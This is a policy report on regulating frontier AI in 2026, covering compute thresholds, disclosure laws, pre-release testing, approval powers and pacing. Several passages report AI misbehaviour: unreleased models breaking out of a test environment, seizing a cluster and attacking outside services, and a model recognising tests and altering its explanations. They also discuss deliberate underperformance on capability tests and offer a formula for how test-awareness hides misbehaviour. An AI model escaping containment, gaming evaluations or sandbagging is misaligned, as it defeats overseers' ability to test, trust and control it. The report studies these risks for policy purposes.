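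A company that modifies someone else's model can do even more training before it takes on a provider's duties. The Commission treats it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the $20 billion model, another company could do up to about $6.7 billion of further training, or roughly 470 times the EU threshold, without becoming a provider. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission could judge such a case differently.

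The guidelines also exclude research compute that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans". That exclusion made sense when people designed every experiment. It is unclear whether it still applies if an AI system runs thousands of experiments and uses the results to design its successor.

Thresholds can also cover too many models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher figure to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission can change the number without a new law. Its research arm has studied other criteria, including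 benchmark results and how widely people use a model, according to *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (MLex, 2025). In California, the Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions every year from 2027, and must favour definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify.

### Companies, models and capabilities

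A spending trigger avoids most of these gaps because it applies however a company divides its $20 billion. It also covers dangers that do not come from any particular model, such as poor protection of a valuable algorithm. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to need fewer updates, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

A company might try to stay under the limit by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking law already has tests for common control, and that evasion would be obvious among so few companies. They have no good answer to a second objection, that dangerous abilities may spread to developers who spend far less than $1 billion. This is a serious limitation because open-weight models are only months behind the leaders.

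Revenue is a weaker measure of a company's importance. New York originally defined a large developer by compute but switched to revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A start-up with $20 billion from investors and no sales would therefore escape the heavier duties in both states, including the duty to report on internal risks.

Capability is the measure closest to what worries officials, but it works badly as the main trigger. The $20 billion model's capabilities could not be measured before training, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers would have a reason not to look for abilities that bring new duties. The EU instead uses capability as a backstop. The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, acting on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific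 panel.

The triggers work best together. Research spending can determine which companies report regularly, a high compute threshold can determine which runs need advance notice, and designation by capability can cover a powerful model that cost little to train. Host countries could add a trigger based on the size of a cluster, since they may have more power over a building's owner than over a foreign developer. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set such a trigger at 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100 chips.

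### What officials need to know before release

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, lists five kinds of information that would help governments follow the automation of AI research:

- general measures of AI capability and of what drives progress
- how well AI systems do the tasks involved in AI research
- how far each company has automated its own research
- how companies manage the resulting risks, and what has gone wrong
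- the documents that describe how each company wants its models to behave

Before a release, the most urgent of these facts are about the company's own operations. A breakdown of compute among pretraining, reinforcement learning, experiments and customers would show whether the company was shifting resources to a new effort. Test results for internal models would show how far ahead they are of anything the public can use. The share of research done by AI matters because automation could speed up progress and leave officials less time to react. Since no single number measures that share, the institute suggests tracking how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI, how often people review the AI's work, and how the number of human researchers changes.

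The laws require only a small part of this:

| What officials need | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a large run | Within two weeks of knowing it will pass 10^25 FLOP | None | None, but large developers must register |
| Division of compute within the company | No; compute and energy used to train each model, on request | No | No |
| Capabilities of internal models | Continuous risk assessment for models that the Act covers | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months | Same as California |
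| Share of research done by AI | No | No | No |

The rules require disclosure at very different times. For a four-month run, the Commission expects the developer to estimate the compute before pretraining starts and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate passes the threshold. California's law applies to a developer as soon as it begins training a frontier model, but the report on that model is not due until outsiders get access to the model. The summaries of internal risk may come earlier, but they give the company's conclusions. A company in California can also choose another reasonable schedule for them, while in New York the state office has to agree to the change.

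The state laws don't require developers to disclose every serious incident. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. The Institute for Progress found that neither SB 53 nor RAISE would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

EU developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The draft code that Caputo describes requires them to write a framework explaining how they will investigate and reduce their models' risks. SB 53 and RAISE require large developers to publish such a framework and follow it. California's reports on new models go to the public, while the EU's comparable disclosures go to regulators (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

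New York could close some of the gaps without a new law. Its register will list only names, addresses, major owners and contact details, but the new office can consider further reporting duties. Some bills in Congress would also go further. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require confidential reports to the Commerce Department on the risks of internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model showed, unprompted, that it could substantially speed up or automate AI research.

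### Checking what companies report

Officials can check the compute a developer reports against the records of the chip owner and the utility. If a developer used 3.4 million H100 chips for four months but reported only 5 × 10^27 FLOP, that would imply 14% utilisation. The report might be accurate, with heavy reinforcement learning explaining the low utilisation, or the developer might have left out part of the run. Officials would need to see the cluster's job records to find out.

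California and New York both considered outside audits and then dropped them. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a version of SB 53 that would have required audits starting in 2030, to give the auditing industry time to develop. The enacted law has no such requirement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York legislators removed a similar requirement. The Institute for Progress proposes placing CAISI staff inside the companies, where they could see major projects and internal models.

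Penalties for false reports are small compared with the cost of these runs. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $20 billion run costs $1 million every nine minutes. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

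Employees may be the only people outside management who know that a developer's report is false. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that their disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

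These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules training runs may notice a hidden run and still not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law would protect a report of illegal conduct. The bans apply only to the frontier developer, so they do not protect employees of its cloud supplier. RAISE has no whistleblower section. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect people who report security weaknesses or dangers to the public.

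### Detecting runs in other countries

The Institute for Progress recommends that US intelligence agencies track foreign compute much as they track nuclear material. The agencies would combine satellite and infrared images with chip records, intercepted communications and human sources.

Satellite images show buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, often while a site is still under construction. They are much less useful for finding smaller runs. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips, drawing only 34 megawatts, could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about five months and could fit in an ordinary industrial building. A developer could also carry out a larger run at a site that already serves customers.

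Power use gives a better idea of how many chips are working. Nearly all the electricity becomes heat, which infrared sensors can detect from above. Grid records would be more precise, but a rival state is unlikely to share them, and a site with its own generators may hardly appear in them. Neither measure shows what the chips are computing.

Counting the chips sold to a country gives an upper limit on the computing power its developers have for training. At 40% utilisation, a rival with a million H100s would need almost 14 months to match the $20 billion run, so American officials could rule out a faster one if they trusted the count. The count would be too low if the rival smuggled in chips, made its own or rented computing power abroad. The limit also rises as chips improve, and it is little help in ruling out small runs, since the same million chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in three days.

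Only human sources and intercepted communications are likely to reveal what a run is for. The institute proposes a joint unit that would watch Chinese regulators, laboratory leaders, researchers and chip companies. Such intelligence can arrive late, and a rival can plant false information, so reports from several kinds of source are much more useful than reports from one. If chip records showed a large delivery, infrared images showed a new site running at full power and an intercepted message mentioned a new model, analysts could be fairly confident that a major run was under way. Finding none of these signs would be much weaker evidence that there was no such run.

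### Cost, trade secrets and leaks

Reporting a $20 billion run would take up a tiny part of its budget, and the developer has to plan its compute anyway. Smaller companies have more reason to object to reporting rules. A run can pass the EU's fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP for about $14 million, so the threshold can burden companies far from the frontier. A higher threshold, or one based on spending, would spare them. Oversight also costs governments money, but New York will charge large developers to cover its oversight office's costs.

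Companies also object that reports would expose trade secrets. SB 53 and RAISE let them redact what they publish if they explain why and keep the full version for five years. The Institute for Progress argues that leading developers in the United States and China probably already understand most of the general technical measures it wants published. It also argues that the public interest in company-level figures outweighs commercial secrecy, except for some details of new breakthroughs. However, it would let companies choose whether to publish research data and require them to disclose only information about risk management, incidents and how models should behave. Companies could then withhold the compute and automation figures that officials most need. Requiring companies to report those figures confidentially would be a better compromise.

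Confidential reports can still leak, and a government office that holds the plans of every leading developer would attract spies. California and New York restrict access to reports on internal use and exempt them from public-records requests. Officials can also limit the damage from a leak by asking for less detail. The EU asks for the compute estimate to only two significant figures, and rounded percentages would be enough to show how a developer divides its compute. A spy who stole such a report would learn roughly how large a run was, which satellite images might show anyway, but not how to repeat it.

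## Testing a model and deciding whether it may be released

A developer's report can tell officials that a large run is under way, but they need tests to find out whether the finished model can break into a bank's computers or help someone make a virus. No US law requires a developer to get federal approval before releasing a model. But in 2026 the Trump administration forced two Anthropic models off the market for 19 days and persuaded OpenAI to delay the general release of one of its models by about two weeks. Three proposals in Congress would give the government a clear legal power to block a model. They differ mainly in who does the testing and whether every release needs permission.

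### From access to a decision

Testers first need access to the model. At a minimum, a developer can give them the interface that customers use. They learn more from a version without the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests, because a persistent user or someone who steals the model may bypass those safeguards. It also helps to read the model's written reasoning, see the developer's test results and train the model a little further to bring out abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal.

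Most schemes place the tests shortly before release, which can be too late. The July attack on Hugging Face, for example, began during one of OpenAI's own tests of unreleased models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Officials could require tests before a company uses a model internally, or on partly trained versions. They would get earlier warning but would have to repeat much of the work on the final version. Testers also need a site that the model can't break out of.

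The tests usually cover three dangers. For hacking, testers put the model in an isolated copy of a computer network and see whether it can find and exploit weaknesses without help. For biological weapons, they ask it to plan and troubleshoot laboratory work, or compare how well beginners do with the model and with an ordinary search engine. For loss of control, they give it a job in a simulated company along with a chance to switch off monitoring, copy its own weights or lie about its work. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds automated AI research, which could speed up the other three. A strong result shows that the model has the ability being tested, but a model may also do badly only because the testers lacked time, tools or skill.

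Somebody then has to judge whether the risk is acceptable. Officials can set limits in advance or decide case by case. Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Competent assessors could easily disagree about that, since nobody can measure the benefits of a general-purpose model before people use it. A fixed limit, such as the ability to take over a well-defended network without human help, is easier to apply but goes out of date.

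Officials also have to decide what to publish. Detailed results could help attackers, and test questions lose their value once they appear in training data. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes publishing the limits and keeping the methods secret. Encryption export rules have long worked this way. Companies could look up the key lengths that triggered a review, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified.

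Officials can approve a release, approve it with conditions or refuse it. Conditions might include starting with a few vetted customers or monitoring for misuse. Officials can later reverse an approval if the developer runs the model on its own servers, but not once the developer has published the weights (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

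A law should also specify what happens if officials miss their deadline. In US merger reviews, companies can generally complete a deal when the waiting period ends, unless the government has asked for more information or gone to court. But a drug company has to wait for approval however long it takes. The merger rule keeps a slow agency from holding companies up, but it gives the public less protection when an agency is too overworked to finish its review. A reasonable compromise for AI would let developers release a model at the deadline unless officials gave written reasons for an extension. Only models that had already crossed a limit in early tests would need explicit approval.

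### When a model recognises a test

Tests are useful only if a model behaves in them as it would in real use. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had misaligned outcomes in 3.4% of cases on an internal test of computer use, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. But when OpenAI tested Astra's ability to evade oversight, the model began to recognise when it was being observed and changed its written explanations accordingly. The lower score could therefore reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests or both.

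A model can behave this way without a long-term plan. Tests often have telltale features, such as invented company names, unusually tidy files and a convenient opportunity to cheat. If training rewards good conduct mostly in situations like these, the model may learn to behave well only there.

A dangerous model that recognises when it is being tested can look safe even after many trials. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *p* of real tasks, recognises a share *r* of tests, and always behaves well in the tests it recognises. Testers will see misbehaviour in *p* × (1 − *r*) of their trials. If *p* is 2% and the model recognises no tests, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 300 trials is 0.98^300, or about 0.2%. If it recognises 90% of tests, that chance rises to about 55%, and testers would need ten times as many trials to be as likely to catch the problem. If it recognised every test,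 they would never see the misbehaviour, however many trials they ran.

By the same formula, if Astra recognised 82% of the tests and GPT-5.6 Sol recognised none, this difference would explain all of Astra's apparent improvement over the older model. The scores alone are not enough to rule this out.

A model that recognizes a test of its ability may also do badly on purpose if a high score would lead to restrictions. Testers can partly guard against this by training the model briefly on the task, because a large jump in performance would suggest that it already had the ability. To study how the model behaves, they can replay real work from inside the company or watch the model in ordinary use. The July text of the FRONTIER Act relies on ordinary use. It counts a model's deception of its developer as a critical safety incident if the deception is meant to defeat monitoring and materially raises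 catastrophic risk, but it excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it.

Reading a model's written reasoning helps for now, since OpenAI found that Astra struggles to hide its reasoning during complex tasks. But a bad test result is much stronger evidence that a model is dangerous than a good result is that it is safe.

### How Washington came to control releases in 2026

Until 2026, federal testing depended entirely on the developers' consent. Anthropic and OpenAI had let CAISI test their models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Three other leading companies later agreed to do the same. CAISI had no power to demand access or delay a release.

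In April Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The company gave access only to selected partners, and the White House began work on an executive order. An early draft asked for 90 days of government access before release, but President Trump chose not to sign it, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong. On 2 June he signed a version with a 30-day limit.

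The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of models' hacking ability. It does not mention biological weapons or loss of control. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. The general public could therefore wait longer than 30 days. The order doesn't specify what happens if the tests are unfinished after 30 days, but since the framework is voluntary, a developer could in principle release the model anyway.

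Trump issued the order under his general authority as president. Just Security, a legal journal, notes that the order cites no specific statute and that a compulsory permit would have required one. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, warn that companies that decline to take part may still be at a disadvantage for government contracts or early access to federal cybersecurity resources.

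CAISI was also ordered to stop publishing its evaluations. The order needed no new law because CAISI is part of the executive branch, but it left outsiders with less evidence for judging the government's next decisions.

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that export controls now applied to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, a publicly available version of Mythos with extra safeguards. Anthropic had to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, because American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and wanted to block the models for Americans as well. One official told Axios that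 the administration had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

The public evidence for the decision was thin. Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and obtained information about weaknesses in websites, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said such information was far more useful to defenders than to attackers. The official who spoke to Axios gave a more practical reason, that the government needed a few weeks to strengthen its own systems. Access returned on 1 July.

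The Commerce Department's power over exports of this kind comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency actions, so companies have few ways to challenge them.

On 26 June, with Anthropic's models still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned to release the model to everyone but changed course at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Officials used no formal legal power this time, but OpenAI had just seen the consequences for a company that turned down a similar request.

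The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August and refused to publish it. Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions* that, by October, outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to the UK's AI Security Institute, which depends on developers' cooperation.

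In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that includes safety assessments by internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external auditors.

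### A licence or a veto?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, though none does so alone. Transformer reached the same conclusion within days of the June order against Anthropic. Just Security had expected the courts to block any compulsory permits not authorized by statute. The administration largely avoided that risk by using an existing export law against one company and making an informal request to the other, without ever announcing a permit scheme.

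The administration's power is probably better described as a veto, which it can use as it chooses, than as licensing. A company applying for a licence normally knows what to submit, what standard it has to meet and how to appeal. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the approvals an "almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reports. Developers cannot plan around such a veto, and customers cannot tell whether a model on the market passed a demanding test or attracted no attention.

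### Should approval be compulsory?

Amodei would regulate frontier models the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. In early 2026 his company still backed transparency laws rather than compulsory tests, because it was unclear what form the risks would take and how best to test for them. He thinks Mythos resolved that uncertainty for hacking and that biological risks may soon follow. Under his plan, a qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block or reverse a release, but only because of those four dangers and with protection against political favouritism.

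The comparison with aircraft has limits. Air crash investigators have decades of crashes to learn from, and an approved design can stay in service for years, whereas AI companies replace their best models every few months. An AI model, unlike an aircraft, may also recognise that it is being tested. Approval tests for AI would therefore be better at stopping a model with an obvious dangerous ability than at certifying that a model is safe. Such tests would still be useful, since Mythos's obvious hacking ability alarmed officials.

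Competition is another reason to make tests compulsory. Senator Adam Schiff told a technology conference in October that companies that put safety first risk falling behind, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Compulsory tests would delay all American developers by a similar amount. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a common safety minimum similarly reduced risk without changing the winner. In December Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before the release of any advanced model.

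Critics fear most that a president would abuse this power. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving the Republican Party, but not the Democrats, early access to a new model, or blocking one company while approving a competitor in which the president's family has invested. This administration had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February over the administration's attempt to declare the company a "supply chain risk", so outsiders could not tell whether the June order was about safety or revenge.

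However, all of this happened without an approval law, so rejecting one would not remove the danger. The center wants Congress to require disclosure and court review, and possibly to give itself the right to overrule the president. Those protections would have to cover export controls too, or an administration that disliked the new procedure could go back to the old one. They should also allow for free-speech claims. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing of weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

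Delay is a more ordinary drawback, but it can be large. Thirty days is about a third of the closed models' 93-day lead over open-weight ones, and queues could make the wait longer. If an agency could test only two models at a time and five developers each submitted one on the same day, the last would wait 90 days for a result. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that an approval requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with releases. Starting tests while the developer is still doing its own would shorten the delay.

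Rules can also protect the companies that help to write them. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that many safety concerns are sincere, but that OpenAI and Anthropic are also vulnerable to cheaper competitors. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI was publicly calling for licences around the time of the first AI Safety Summit. By June 2026, however, the company was saying that government approval should not become the long-term default.

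High thresholds would not help a large open-weight developer, which cannot recall a model and so might never satisfy a cautious regulator. But leading companies do not always want strict rules. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) says that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even have made it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Legislators have good reason to be wary of any company's draft, strict or lenient.

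RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on releases and exports could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. The commercial risk is more serious than the risk to innovation, because a developer can continue its research while a release is held back. A foreign business that loses its AI supplier overnight, as Anthropic's customers did, has a strong reason to choose a Chinese model that it can run itself. Advance notice and firm deadlines would reduce that risk.

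Open-weight developers soon catch up, so delaying a model's release is worthwhile mainly when somebody uses the time, for example to repair vulnerable software. The clearinghouse that the June order set up to coordinate such repairs may be more useful than the order's framework for early access.

On balance, a narrow approval law with published limits, deadlines and appeals would be better than the present veto. The case for it is much weaker if Congress leaves out the appeals or gives the testers too few staff.

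### Auditors, embedded evaluators and rules abroad

Hashim and colleagues report that all three federal proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July would have stopped states from adding duties on audits and incident reports, but one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, has since revised it.

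The FRONTIER Act prescribes the least and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July text would require a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check that it follows its own safety framework. A company could pass the audit by following a weak framework, so for the largest developers a government-licensed verifier would also judge whether the framework was good enough. The largest developers are those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. A start-up without sales would be exempt from both requirements and from the heavier duties in California and New York.

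Auditors have a reason to please the companies that pay them. To counter this, the July text says a verifier can lose its licence if models it assessed turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a reason to report bad news, though a serious failure may come to light only after the harm is done.

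MONITOR would also use independent organisations for testing, but would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal use and release. Its sponsors include a Republican, Celeste Maloy. The bill would include civil penalties and emergency powers, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow.

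On 30 November, Amodei similarly proposed independent evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Evaluators inside a company can see failed tests, internal models and records of ordinary work, where a model is less likely to be reacting to signs that it is being tested. But they may grow too close to their colleagues or hope for a job at the company, so the government would need to rotate them and restrict their later employment. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a private industry built from scratch.

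SAFE's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill early in 2027, those measures would begin in the second half of 2028. At recent growth rates, a developer could carry out a run the size of the $20 billion example about a year earlier.

Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*. The audits may reveal that a developer has broken its own rules, but they can easily miss a model that the developer trains and releases between audits.

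The EU does not require approval before release either. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself, require its developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion, far above California's maximum. The Commission can act on evidence from real use, but it may do so only after the model has spread.

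China's 2023 rules on generative AI come closer to requiring advance permission. Before launching a public service that could influence public opinion, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the internet regulator. In practice, the regulator reviews chatbots before launch. Official testing guidance from 2024 concentrates on content, including political speech, discrimination and privacy. The 2023 rules do not apply to models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public, so a powerful internal model could escape this review.

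| Law or proposal | Who tests or audits | Is approval needed before release? | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (proposal) | Independent auditors and licensed verifiers | No | Commerce can suspend development or deployment |
| MONITOR Act (proposal) | Independent verification organisations | Yes | Government can refuse approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Model must meet federal standards | Commerce can block release or issue emergency orders |
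| Illinois law (audits from 2028) | Independent auditors, once a year | No | The audit itself cannot stop a release |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Developers, with Commission evaluations where needed | No | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| China's 2023 rules (in force) | Providers, followed by the regulator's review | In practice, for public chatbots | Regulator can hold up the filing or act against the service |

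## Setting the pace of development across rival companies

An approval law can keep a dangerous model off the market, but the developer can still use that model to build the next one. Pacing means deliberately controlling how soon companies develop AI above a given capability, whether or not they sell it. By the end of 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both supported pacing in principle but disagreed about how to measure a limit, and no government had imposed one.

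### Why no company slows alone for long

A company that pauses alone loses time and customers, while the danger from its competitors' models remains. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, the same coordination failure that Dasdan describes. Investors add to the pressure to keep going, since roughly 40% of the US stock market is now tied to expectations about AI.

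Developers sometimes slow down for weeks or months. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, according to Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June, and Dario Amodei later wrote that it had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. On 30 November, in the second part of his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is nearly half of the best closed models' 93-day lead over the best open-weight model.

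Outsiders cannot check such delays. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see training begin. Smaller research runs continue during the delay and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A competitor has little reason to match a pause it cannot see or measure. OpenAI similarly complains that it makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

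### What the July letter asked for

The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. On the first day, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it, and the count had reached 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison (2026) wrote about it. Its only request is that the US government support international work on the technology and institutions needed to control the speed of automated AI development, and it does not yet ask anyone to slow down.

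The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed. xAI was missing, which matters because if one leading developer ignores a limit, the others have a reason to abandon it.

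Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, complained that the letter understated that danger. The letter's vagueness probably helped to attract signatures, but it left open who would slow down, by how much and on what evidence. Amodei went further in September, when the first part of "We Must Pace the Frontier" called for slower development. According to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*, Altman agreed with him and supported giving independent evaluators access to companies' systems.

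### Is automated research speeding up progress?

AI companies have automated a lot of their work. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of its code. The Institute for Progress reports that the length of software tasks models can complete, measured by how long they take people, doubles about every seven months. In an experiment by Anthropic, the company's models improved performance on an open problem in AI safety by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days.

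Progress may not speed up as much as these figures suggest. If writing code takes 40% of a project's time and AI cuts that to nothing, the project still takes 60% as long as before, because somebody still has to choose the experiments and wait for them to run.

The research organisation METR measured this more directly by asking six AI models to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already heavily optimised. Each could spend up to $10,000. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain, so the best agent was cheaper than people only for budgets up to about $3,300. Both models are older than GPT-6 and Fable 5.2, so the result probably understates what agents can do now.

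Measures of overall progress are also mixed. Anthropic's own benchmarks show faster improvement with its Mythos models than with their predecessors, but Epoch AI's index showed no acceleration as of August. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Yet The News International reported that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in its recent gains, in an interview published on 29 November. The October finding is the stronger evidence for the period it covers because it is based on a capability index that had risen steadily.

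OpenAI reports that its pretraining results improved much faster in 2026, but Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* notes that the company credits mainly long-term research and compute, and automation only in part. Pachocki thinks AI could produce many fundamental advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027. He bases this on mathematics, where OpenAI's models had worked on open problems for over a year before an upgrade suddenly led to one important result after another.

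The evidence so far supports preparing to slow AI development more strongly than it supports slowing it now. Officials who wait until an acceleration is clear in the data may have little time to design a response.

### Stopping new training

The AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, published the most detailed options for the United States in *How to pace the US frontier*, a week after the letter. The group proposes four measures and would begin with the simplest, a temporary stop on improving frontier models, including internal ones. The government could impose this by requiring each company to use all its compute to serve outside customers. Companies would still earn money from existing models but would have no chips free to train new ones. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order this with little preparation.

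Auditors inside each company would check its job records. This would be fairly easy because any training run would break the rule, regardless of its purpose.

A company that expected the order could generate and store large amounts of training data beforehand. During the stop, its researchers could keep finding more efficient methods without using many chips. A burst of data generation just before the stop, or a leap in capability soon after it, would suggest that the companies had only postponed their progress.

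The strict version of the stop leaves no compute for safety research either, which wastes much of the time it gains. It would also be expensive. At least two thirds of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, so the company would have to sell about three times as much computing to customers as it did then, or leave chips idle. The forecasters therefore treat the stop as a temporary measure.

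### Reserving compute for customers and safety research

A longer-lasting rule would set minimum shares of compute for certain uses. A frontier company might have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Anthropic's compute bill was running at about $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, so 5% would be about $2 billion a year. A $20 billion training run would use up ten years of that allowance.

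Third-party auditors would need enough access to confirm that a company's customers were real. Otherwise, the company could sell computing to a friendly firm, have that firm generate practice attempts for reinforcement learning, and buy back the graded results. The AI Futures Project proposes banning companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on records of customer use. It also proposes protecting whistleblowers who report a breach.

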